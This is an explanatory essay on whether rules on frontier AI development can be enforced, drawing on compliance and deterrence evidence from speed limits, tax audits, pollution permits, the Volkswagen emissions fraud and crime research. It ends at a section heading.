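# Can rules on AI development be enforced?

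## What does it mean to enforce a rule on AI development?

Rules on AI development govern how companies, governments and other groups may build AI systems, rather than how people may use them afterwards. Some are ordinary laws, such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Others are only drafts, including several proposed treaties that would ban the largest AI projects. Enforcement means everything an authority does to detect, stop and punish violations. People who study the subject disagree about whether enforcement could work well enough to matter, partly because they differ on the technical facts and partly because they expect rules to achieve different things.

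### Training runs, and why people count operations

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers choose a structure and some starting values, and a computer then gradually adjusts the values while it works through an enormous collection of examples. This computation is called a training run. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025), developers usually begin with pre-training on broad data, which gives the model its general knowledge, and then take cheaper steps. These include fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples and typically costs less than 1% of the original run. Anyone who obtains a finished model can therefore alter it for a small fraction of what it cost to make. Some developers publish open-weight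 models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

Pre-training takes specialised chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and time. Analysts usually measure computing hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips from the American company Nvidia that would match it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic and Amazon's centre at New Carlisle is about half that size. By Epoch AI's estimate, it represents about $35 billion of capital and has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly what a million American homes use. Developers also have to filter the data. For an early language model, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of web text to 570 gigabytes. Staff then have to keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks or months. Epoch AI estimates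 that a run stops making economic sense after about nine months.

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that the chips perform. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros. Pistillo and colleagues compare the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed. Writers easily confuse the two. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the EU's figure of 10^25 as a number of operations per second, but the figure in the law is a total.

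An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a large training run might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. That would take about nine and a half months on ten thousand H100s, a month on a hundred thousand, and about two days on Colossus 2 if its owner used the whole site. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a public estimate, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020.

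A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. Lawmakers use it because dangerous abilities are hard to regulate directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Training computation tracks performance fairly well, and a developer can estimate it before starting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to anything above a fixed value.

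A threshold on training computation is a rough tool. Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Better training methods also keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, though they want to base a global pause on such thresholds.

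### Kinds of rule, kinds of actor

The lightest rules require developers only to disclose information. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A developer can break a reporting rule by failing to report or by giving a false figure, and an authority that relies on what the developer reports may never find out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that developers have reported their computation accurately or disclosed every relevant run.

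Other rules set conditions that a developer must meet before training or before release, such as an audit, a safety test or a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* envisions a system in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky models. If a company releases a model without meeting the conditions, the authority can often still repair the damage by ordering the model off the market. This helps less when the danger begins with training.

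Other rules ban training above a set amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set such a limit, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Several proposals also require supervision below the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), for example, would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and forbid them from 10^24. The choice of limit greatly changes the enforcement problem. By the arithmetic above, a hundred H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in nine and a half months, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility of that size fits inside a twelve-metre container.

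How hard a rule is to enforce also depends on who might break it. A large company under the authority's jurisdiction has an address, bank accounts, contracts with chip suppliers and employees who may talk. Only a few companies are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a regulator can identify them all. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, each is likely to train such a model only once or twice a year. The regulator's concern is that a company will hide violations inside a legitimate business, or use clever lawyers to keep to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

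Heavy fines do little to deter a small or hidden group that the authority cannot find. Bernabei and colleagues have in mind criminal networks and terrorist groups, which might train their own model or, more cheaply, fine-tune one that somebody else has released.

A state can run a forbidden project itself or shelter a company that does. It writes its own laws, controls its own police and can turn inspectors away at the border. Other states can bargain with it, threaten it or attack it, but no higher court can send officers to shut the project down. Bernabei and colleagues discuss an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material. Such a body would check for violations, but governments would still have to decide how to respond to them.

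### Enforceability is a matter of degree

Asking whether a rule "can be enforced" invites a yes or a no, and hardly any real rule deserves either. It is more useful to ask how far four things hold:

1. The authority notices violations.
2. It notices them in time.
3. It can stop them.
4. The violations that still get through are rare enough for the rule to do its job.

Whether an authority can notice AI development depends mostly on the scale of the development. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could still find most facilities of around 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owners didn't try to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

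Timing matters more in enforcing rules on AI development than in most areas of law. A tax office can discover a false return three years late and still collect the money with interest. If the danger lies in the finished model, the authority has to act before the training run ends, which may give it nine months or two days. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* describes the same problem with treaties. A country already operating many AI chips under an agreement could withdraw and use them however it liked, and the other side might need to intervene rapidly to protect itself.

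Stopping a violation requires powers beyond those needed to detect it. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not cover the response. A court order and cutting off the power would probably be enough to stop a company. The options against a state range from diplomatic protest to sanctions to force, and each depends on someone being willing to use it.

A rule's compliance rate is the share of those bound by it who obey it, or the share of the acts it covers that comply. A rate that is too low for one rule can be adequate for another, depending on each rule's purpose.

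### A rule that drivers break every day

On 17 September 2023, Wales cut the default speed limit on most residential and busy pedestrian streets from 30mph to 20mph. Transport for Wales' *Vehicle speed monitoring data* covers about six million vehicles in each period, at 38 sites on main through roads. In summer 2025, 51.5% of vehicles were travelling at 24mph or less, the agency's cut-off for compliance. The mean speed was 25.2mph, which is above the limit.

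Traffic had still slowed. Before the change, the mean speed was 28.5mph, and only 22.6% of vehicles kept to 24mph or less. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025) also shows the share driving at 35mph or more falling from 10.4% to 3.9%. When five sites in Wrexham went back to a 30mph limit in 2025, the mean speed there rose from 25.5mph in July to 27.9mph in September. The data cover only a few weeks at a few sites, and the agency warns against generalising from them, but they suggest that the 20mph limit had been holding speeds down even among drivers who exceeded it.

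Injury collisions fell as well. Police recorded 1,469 on 20mph and 30mph roads in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2022, according to the Welsh Government. Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the number had been dropping for a decade. But Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) found that collisions on these roads fell by 22.5% in Wales between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, compared with 4.7% in England, and rose slightly in Scotland. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR explainer* still urges caution about cause and effect. It recommends three years of data on either side of the change and notes that there are no official figures for traffic on roads with different limits. It seems likely, but not settled, that the limit made Welsh roads safer even though about half the drivers on the monitored roads broke it.

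Drivers break speed limits across Great Britain, not only in Wales. On 30mph roads, 43% of cars exceed the limit when traffic flows freely, but only 4% do so by more than 10mph, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). Police do enforce the limits, and in England and Wales they issued 2.52 million fixed penalty notices for speeding in 2022.

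A speed limit can still work despite all this because the harm from speeding comes in small amounts. Transport for Wales cites research from 2000 which found that each 1mph reduction in mean speed in towns is associated with 2% to 7% fewer collisions. A driver who slows from 29mph to 25mph makes the street safer even though he is still breaking the law. One driver at 60mph may kill somebody, but that does not cancel the benefit of everyone else slowing down.

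Some AI rules work in much the same way. If nine developers in ten publish honest safety reports, the public still learns from those nine reports. With a limit on training, the effect of partial compliance depends on the limit's purpose. Partial compliance would still achieve part of a slowdown across the whole field, but one successful violation could defeat a limit meant to ensure that nobody ever builds a particular kind of system.

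### The dispute in four premises

The disagreement about enforcing AI rules starts from claims that both camps can accept, at least as stated:

1. People and firms obey most regulations most of the time.
2. Somebody breaks nearly every regulation at some point.
3. Some rules on AI may fail if anyone violates them even once.
4. Many actors could attempt a violation.

The third premise covers only a few rules, chiefly bans on systems that could cause a worldwide catastrophe by themselves, and a reader who doubts that such systems are possible will give it little weight. The fourth premise depends on where a limit is set and when. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so others had much of the hardware. Epoch AI also projects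 that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will reach the tens or hundreds by 2030, though one company can make several of these models.

Sceptics conclude that a ban of this kind cannot work, because people will try to break it, no authority can stop every attempt, and one success may be enough to defeat its purpose. They think the effort and intrusive powers it requires would be better used elsewhere. *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, contrasts the strong global regulation that many people now demand with the tools societies normally use against harm, which are legal liability where law is available and the threat of retaliation where it is not.

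Supporters of a ban conclude instead that if one violation may be too many, governments need enforcement strict enough to prevent even one, far stricter than anything they apply to drivers. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that some nations might be reckless enough to go ahead anyway. It says a treaty would therefore need real monitoring and enforcement, and points to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

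Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether the second premise supports a prediction about AI. Experience of routine violation comes largely from rules like the speed limit, which millions of people could break every day and which the police enforce with modest penalties. Supporters doubt that this experience applies to a rule that far fewer organisations could break, each of which would need scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Sceptics reply that the number of capable organisations will grow as training gets cheaper, and that states are harder to police than motorists.

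## How often do people and firms obey regulations, and why?

People who break a rule usually hide it, so to measure compliance a regulator has to inspect people it has no reason to suspect, or hold records that a violator cannot easily falsify. The United States has unusually detailed figures on compliance with federal tax and water pollution rules, though even these have large gaps.

### Federal tax

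The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, estimates the share of tax legally owed that people and firms pay voluntarily and on time, which its *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) calls the voluntary compliance rate. Because the rate is a share of dollars, one very rich evader can lower it as much as thousands of waiters who hide their tips. For 2022, the latest year available, the IRS (2024) put the rate at about 85%, which left $696 billion unpaid at the deadline. It expected late payments and enforcement to recover $90 billion of that and raise the share paid to 86.9%. The IRS's *Tax gap estimates for tax years 2014-2016* and the older estimates published with it range from about 82% to 85% for every period since 2001.

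McDermott (2023), in *The Federal Tax Gap*, a report for the US Congress, explains where these numbers come from. The IRS audits a partly random sample of tax returns, with extra returns from groups that have complicated taxes or have underreported in the past. Some auditors find more than others, so the agency estimates what they would all have found if they were as good as the most successful ones. If some auditors find that people leave out 5% of a certain kind of income and others find 10%, the IRS treats 10% as the true figure. According to independent research that McDermott cites, this correction roughly tripled the estimates of unreported income for 2006 to 2013, which means that about two-thirds of the unreported income in those estimates was income that no auditor had found.

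The estimate could be too low, because auditors are bad at finding money abroad. McDermott describes a study of people who disclosed foreign accounts soon after a random audit; in 93% of cases the audit had missed the offshore wealth. The estimate could also be too high, because the IRS does not remove findings that a supervisor or an appeal later overturns. Nobody knows how much of the gap is evasion and how much is honest error. The IRS (2022) gives no margins of error and says it lacks the data to cover offshore activity, digital assets and corporate tax fully.

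The rate's apparent steadiness since 2016 is little evidence that compliance has held steady, because the IRS projects the 2022 figure largely from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns and assumes that people still behave the same way. An update was due in autumn 2025, but Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that it is still delayed and that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are.

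People misreport less of their income when someone else also reports it to the IRS. They misreport only about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. The figure is 6% for income such as dividends and pensions, which a third party reports but usually without withholding tax. It is 55% for income that hardly anyone else reports, such as the profits of a small business with a single owner. McDermott compares an engineer on a $500,000 salary with a business owner who earns the same. At the average rates, the engineer would leave out $5,000 and the owner $275,000, though both face the same law and tax authority.

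### An audit experiment in Denmark

Employees might be more honest than business owners, or have simpler taxes. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, examined the question with the help of the Danish tax authority. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and randomly chose half for a thorough audit. The authority deliberately did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees from both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that the chance was one in two.

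In the first round, auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income third parties reported and on roughly 40% of the income only they themselves reported. Third parties reported around 95% of all income, so Danes as a whole evaded little. Danish employers and banks send their figures directly to the tax authority, which fills in much of the tax return itself. A worker who lowered the number would contradict a record the authority already held.

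The audits and letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, where almost nothing needed correcting. Whether someone had income that nobody else reported predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics such as age and sex. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay because they cannot cheat, and that many people who can cheat do so.

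The experiment is limited because the researchers could not assign third-party reporting at random, as they did audits and letters. Self-employed people also handle more cash and keep more complicated books, so they have more chances to make mistakes. But the American figures show nearly the same contrast, in a country with a different tax system and less trust in government, so unusual Danish honesty is an unlikely explanation for the result. Auditors also overlook some cash income, so the true contrast is probably larger than the measured one.

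### Water pollution permits

American facilities that discharge wastewater from a pipe need a permit that limits what they may release. Operators test their own water and send the results to the state or to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* covers about 46,000 facilities that hold individual permits. In 2018, 20.3% of them were in "significant noncompliance", a category that includes both serious excess pollution and failure to submit reports. The rate had been above 20% for decades, according to the EPA (2022). The agency and 47 states then set out to halve it. It fell to 9.0% in 2022 and was 9.3% in 2023, the latest figure.

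The EPA credits electronic reporting, which it made compulsory in 2015, and more than 600 meetings with states about how to deal with particular violators. It also gave technical help to small sewage works, some of which had broken the rules because they lacked money or expertise.

It is less clear how much cleaner the water became. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme halfway through. GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2021) found that only about 70% of facilities had complete enough data for the EPA to track them, and that the data contained errors. It concluded that the EPA could not be certain it was making progress. By late 2022 the EPA had adequate data for about 96% of facilities. Because it leaves facilities with incomplete data out of the rate, this change makes the rate harder to compare with 2018's. A fall of 11.3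 percentage points across 46,000 facilities would mean about 5,200 fewer violators, but the EPA reports roughly 4,000 fewer, probably because the group it was measuring had grown.

Some of the improvement may also have been in paperwork. A facility whose only serious violation is a missing report can leave the list by filing it, even if its discharges stay the same. As of December 2024, GAO was still asking the EPA for figures on how much pollution the effort had prevented.

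The 46,000 facilities are also a small part of the 502,435 that had water permits in 2024, according to *Permitting and Compliance Monitoring Activities for Major Programs* (2025) by ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies. Most operate under general permits, which set the same terms for many similar sites, and the headline rate does not cover them. State and federal regulators monitored roughly one facility in thirteen that year.

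Firms that never apply for a permit do not appear in the rate. From 2012 to 2021, View, a glass manufacturer, discharged 250,000 gallons a day of wastewater containing metals from its Mississippi factory without the permit it needed.

Some known violators also continue for years. *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), a report by the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, used the EPA's own database to count 3,001 facilities that had been in significant noncompliance with water law for at least three years. Only 2% of facilities with water violations had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. The report also found that the federal government filed 16 civil lawsuits against polluters of all kinds in the first year of President Trump's second term, compared with 67 in President Biden's first year. The EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance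 Annual Results Report* (2026) presents the twelve months to September 2025 as a success, with 2,127 civil cases concluded, the most in nine years. That period only partly overlaps with the first year of Trump's second term. Both counts can be right, because most cases are small administrative ones that never reach a court.

### The Harrington paradox

About nine in ten facilities with individual permits have no recorded serious violations, even though violators have little reason to expect punishment. Economists call this kind of pattern the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington. His *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) started from the observation that American pollution inspectors rarely visited firms and seldom fined the violators they found, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time.

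In the simplest economic model of compliance, a firm compares the cost of obeying with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Suppose obeying costs $100,000 a year, an inspector comes once every twenty years on average, and the fine is $50,000. Breaking the rule then costs an average of $2,500 a year, and a firm that cared only about money would break it.

Harrington's explanation was that regulators remember past violations. Suppose they keep a watch list and inspect the firms on it every second year on average. A firm joins the list when an inspector catches it breaking the rule, and leaves when an inspector finds it complying. Breaking the rule while on the list costs $25,000 a year in expected fines, much less than the $100,000 a year it costs to obey. But obeying for about two years gets the firm off the list, and it can then expect about twenty years of light inspection.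 If it obeys only while on the list, it pays for two years of compliance and one fine every twenty-two years. That averages about $11,400 a year, compared with the $25,000 a year it would end up paying if it never obeyed. The watch list therefore makes some compliance worthwhile when neither the fine nor the inspections would do so alone.

However, the firm in this example still breaks the rule in twenty of twenty-two years. Harrington's model can explain why a firm would sometimes obey at these costs, but not why most firms would obey most of the time, unless obeying costs much less.

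The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. In a 2006 paper, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle found from Norwegian inspection records that minor violations were common. Serious violations were rare, and firms had good reason to expect harsh punishment for them. American water permits also fit the paradox imperfectly, since a fifth of the facilities were in serious violation for decades. Regulators can also see more than the number of inspections suggests, because operators report on themselves and can go to prison for knowingly filing a false report. An operator willing to risk a small fine for excess pollution may therefore still report it.

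### Cost, conscience and reputation

Much everyday compliance probably happens because it costs firms little. Once a factory has bought and installed its treatment equipment, switching it off saves only the running costs. The firm makes the expensive decision earlier, when it applies for its permit and the regulator is paying attention.

Many people also obey because they think they should. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and about half of them again a year later. People who regarded the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. People who thought the procedures were fair were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate. But Tyler relied on self-reports, and his survey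 cannot establish that fair treatment causes obedience, because law-abiding people may simply think better of the police.

A church tax in Bavaria provides a more direct test, because the parishes had never enforced it. In a 2016 study, Nadja Dwenger and colleagues compared what members owed with what they paid, and found that about a fifth paid in full. Conscience alone therefore produced some compliance, but far less than the 99% that the IRS finds for wages.

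Firms also worry about their reputations, but how much a violation damages a reputation depends on who it hurts. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that American companies accused of environmental violations lost about as much market value as their legal penalties would explain, so little of the loss could be attributed to reputation. In 2008, Karpoff and two other colleagues found that companies that had falsified their accounts lost more than seven times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. Investors and customers stop trusting a firm that has cheated them, but they may not mind much if its pollution harms other people.

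### Volkswagen

Volkswagen broke American emissions law from the 2009 model year until 2015, even though it was one of the largest carmakers in the world, had a famous brand, and needed regulators' approval for every new model. Its engineers had not found a way to meet the US limit on nitrogen oxides with a diesel car that enough customers would want to buy. They wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 11 million cars with such software worldwide, including about half a million in the United States.

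The official test never exposed the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions in 2013 by putting portable equipment in a few diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and published the results in 2014. They were not looking for fraud, and the non-profit that commissioned the work had hoped to show that diesel cars could be clean. Californian regulators then ran their own tests, and Volkswagen gave them false explanations for more than a year before it confessed.

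The truck and engine maker Hino also cheated on emissions rules, as Volkswagen did. It falsified emissions data and concealed software functions from 2010 to 2019, according to the EPA, and more than 105,000 of its illegal engines ended up in American trucks.

If compliance had been measured by the laboratory test, all the Volkswagens would have counted as legal. The company had reasons to comply, since it dealt with the same regulators year after year and had a reputation to lose. But complying would have meant giving up a product it badly wanted to sell, and the regulators could see only how the cars behaved in a test.

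### How far AI developers resemble firms that comply

Compliance tends to be high where somebody independent reports the relevant facts, where obeying takes little money or effort, where the regulator will deal with the same firm again, and where people accept the rule as legitimate. Frontier developers clearly meet the third condition, because they will need permits, electricity and customers for years, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to keep track of each one. This does not show whether they have obeyed the laws that already bind them.

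Independent reporting covers part of what AI developers do. Chip suppliers know how many chips a developer has bought, and electricity companies know how much power its sites draw, but neither knows what the chips are computing. At present, authorities rely on developers to report the size of their training runs, much as tax authorities rely on small business owners to report their income. A law could change that by requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing capacity, to report large runs as employers report wages. This would work less well for a developer that owns its data centres or whose cloud supplier is also a major investor in it.

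Employees could be another check. Three of the researchers from the Danish experiment, Henrik Kleven, Claus Thustrup Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez, later argued that large firms find it hard to cheat on tax because many people see the accounts and any one of them could report the fraud. A frontier training run also takes a large staff. But some of Volkswagen's engineers and managers knew about the software, and it still stayed secret for years.

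How much a developer loses by obeying depends on the rule. A developer already knows roughly how much computation it has used, so reporting the total takes almost no effort. A ban on larger runs could deprive it of the product its whole business depends on, and it would expect to lose still more if it suspected that a competitor was cheating. Its position would then be closer to Volkswagen's than to that of a factory whose treatment equipment is already running. Concern for its reputation would not do much to deter cheating either, since a developer that secretly exceeded the limit would probably give its customers a better model.

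Legitimacy is harder to judge. If Tyler is right, developers and their staff would be more willing to accept a limit that they thought an authority had set fairly and applied equally to their rivals. The evidence from the Bavarian parishes suggests that this would secure some compliance, but not enough for a limit that must never be broken. A high compliance rate among well-known developers would also reveal little about a group that had never registered with the regulator, because that group, like View's factory, would be missing from the figures until somebody found it.

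## Do severe penalties make people comply?

If too many people break a rule despite habit, conscience and concern for reputation, a government can increase the penalty. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974) gave economists their standard method for calculating how large a penalty has to be. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain more or lose less from offending.

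### The price of a violation

In Becker's calculation, which firms seem to defy in the Harrington paradox, a violator who cares only about money weighs the gain against the average penalty, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million from a forbidden training run, and the fine is $600 million. If the chance of getting caught is one in six, the fine costs the developer $100 million on average, equal to its gain. It will obey if it thinks the chance is higher and go ahead if it thinks the chance is lower. A $1 million fine would not deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught, because it would still come out $99 million ahead.

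These figures assume that the developer keeps what it gained. If the authority also confiscates the gain, getting caught costs $700 million, and the break-even chance falls to one in seven. Even the $1 million fine would then deter a developer, but only one that thought its chance of getting caught was above 99%. The gain is also hard to confiscate when it is know-how or a model that other people have already copied.

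As the chance of getting caught falls, the fine has to rise in proportion. To deter the same violation, it would have to exceed $2 billion if the authority caught one violator in twenty, and $10 billion if one in a hundred. Becker saw that governments might like raising fines because police and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs almost nothing to impose. If only the average penalty mattered, the cheapest policy would be to catch hardly anybody and ruin the few who were caught. He thought this helped explain why Britain and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching few offenders.

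A one-in-six chance of losing $600 million may not deter as well as a one-in-three chance of losing $300 million, even though both cost $100 million on average. The larger fine is a stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk, while the higher chance of getting caught is a stronger deterrent for people who enjoy it. People with experience of the courts generally believed that the chance of conviction deterred crime more than the severity of the punishment, and early studies of American felonies found the same. Becker inferred from this that offenders tend to enjoy risk.

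He wanted to minimise the combined cost of the harm, the policing and the punishment, which usually means tolerating some offences. In his analysis, a government should generally set both a higher penalty and a higher chance of catching offenders for more damaging offences. A rule that a single violation could defeat would therefore call for heavy spending on detection as well as a large fine.

### Certainty and severity

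Later research on crime has mostly supported the belief that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Daniel Nagin reviewed that research in *Deterrence* and concluded, more specifically, that the chance of being caught is what deters people. He found little evidence either way on whether making conviction or prison more likely after an arrest also deters them.

Several of the studies that Nagin finds most convincing looked at sudden increases in penalties. In Florida, offenders who turn 18 move from juvenile courts to adult courts, which punish them much more heavily, yet David Lee and Justin McCrary found almost no drop in offending at 18. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors began seeking much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with a criminal record, with no apparent effect on gun homicides. California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. People with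 two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third, and their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction. But keeping someone in prison for that long probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

Nagin concludes that each extra year in prison deters less than the one before, so lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. He does not conclude that punishment is unnecessary. The certainty of being caught deters people only if they expect something unpleasant to follow.

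The evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime comes largely from studies of policing. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, the police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar locations. In Washington, terror alerts increased the number of officers around the National Mall by perhaps half, for reasons unrelated to ordinary crime, and crime there fell. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economics literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. In a separate study of American cities from 1960 to 2010, they estimated that 10% more police reduces crime, weighted by its cost to society, by about 5%.

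These results come from robbery, burglary, car theft, drug dealing and gun violence, and may not carry over to companies. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), longer sentences fail to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers who can look up the maximum fine. Nagin also points out that people who are arrested can lose friends and a job whatever their sentence, which makes getting caught a punishment in itself. A company under investigation may suffer something similar, but the pollution cases showed that investors do not always care.

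Evidence from wartime Denmark also suggests caution. After the German occupiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud and similar crimes changed less. A secret training run is more like fraud than robbery, because an organisation would plan it over months and police on patrol would not notice it.

### What deters companies

There is less research on corporate offences. *What Works* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) is a meta-analysis that combines 80 estimates, from 58 studies, of how much an intervention changed offending. The interventions were new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, or combinations of these. Used alone, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and that result varied between types of study. Combinations worked more consistently, on individuals as well as companies.

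Punishment may still deter companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier and larger review by much the same team, covered 106 studies and found that laws had a small deterrent effect, but rated the quality of the evidence as low. Older studies found effects more often, possibly because they had weaker designs. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, rates its confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review as "low". With so few good studies, a real effect of punishment could easily have been missed.

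Reviews of environmental enforcement are more encouraging. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) surveyed mostly American studies and found that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the targeted firm and at others, and also reduce pollution. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack) added evidence from research on tax and workplace safety, and from laboratory experiments. It also found important deterrent effects, but concluded that deterrence alone cannot explain how firms behave.

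*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) reports one of the largest effects. The study followed 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills recorded 423 violations, but regulators imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000, for the pollution studied. Yet one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

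A fine of $48,000 is small for a large paper mill, so its size can hardly explain a two-thirds drop in violations. Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation, because when one mill paid, the others learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. In Becker's terms, the fine made them expect a higher chance of punishment. The mills were also easy to catch, because they reported their own discharges every month. Only a little over 2% were in violation in an average month to begin with, so the drop raised compliance from about 98% to about 99%.

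Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, compared the two using records from 508 large chemical plants between 1995 and 2001. Where enforcement was already strong, raising either the likelihood or the size of penalties reduced pollution, and likelihood had the larger effect. Where enforcement was weak, raising either one was followed by more pollution. They explain this by arguing that a small threat can undermine managers' own wish to obey without frightening them enough to make up for it. However, the plants discharged on average 32% of what their permits allowed, so much of the variation was among plants already well within the law. Earnhart and Friesen also note that laboratory experiments, unlike the crime studies, have found that severity deters more than certainty. The evidence that certainty deters more than severity is therefore weaker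 for companies than for street crime.

The closest thing to an experiment on inspections comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no detectable loss of jobs or sales. A Department of Labor review rated the causal evidence "moderate". The researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves.

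The same three economists then examined a federal programme that had chosen many of its inspections by lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The analysis they had committed to in advance covered 13,251 workplaces and found a smaller effect, 4% fewer serious injuries where an inspection took place, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. The 4% estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. It is probably a little too low, because inspectors later visited about a quarter of the comparison group.

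Inspections therefore seem to reduce injuries by 4% to 9%, which is worthwhile at about $3,400 a visit. The federal safety agency and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces they cover, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by targeting its inspections better. Frontier AI has few enough companies that regulators could visit them all. But none of these studies describes a rule that nobody breaks, and a training limit that must never be broken would need far more than a 9% improvement.

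### Where severity runs out

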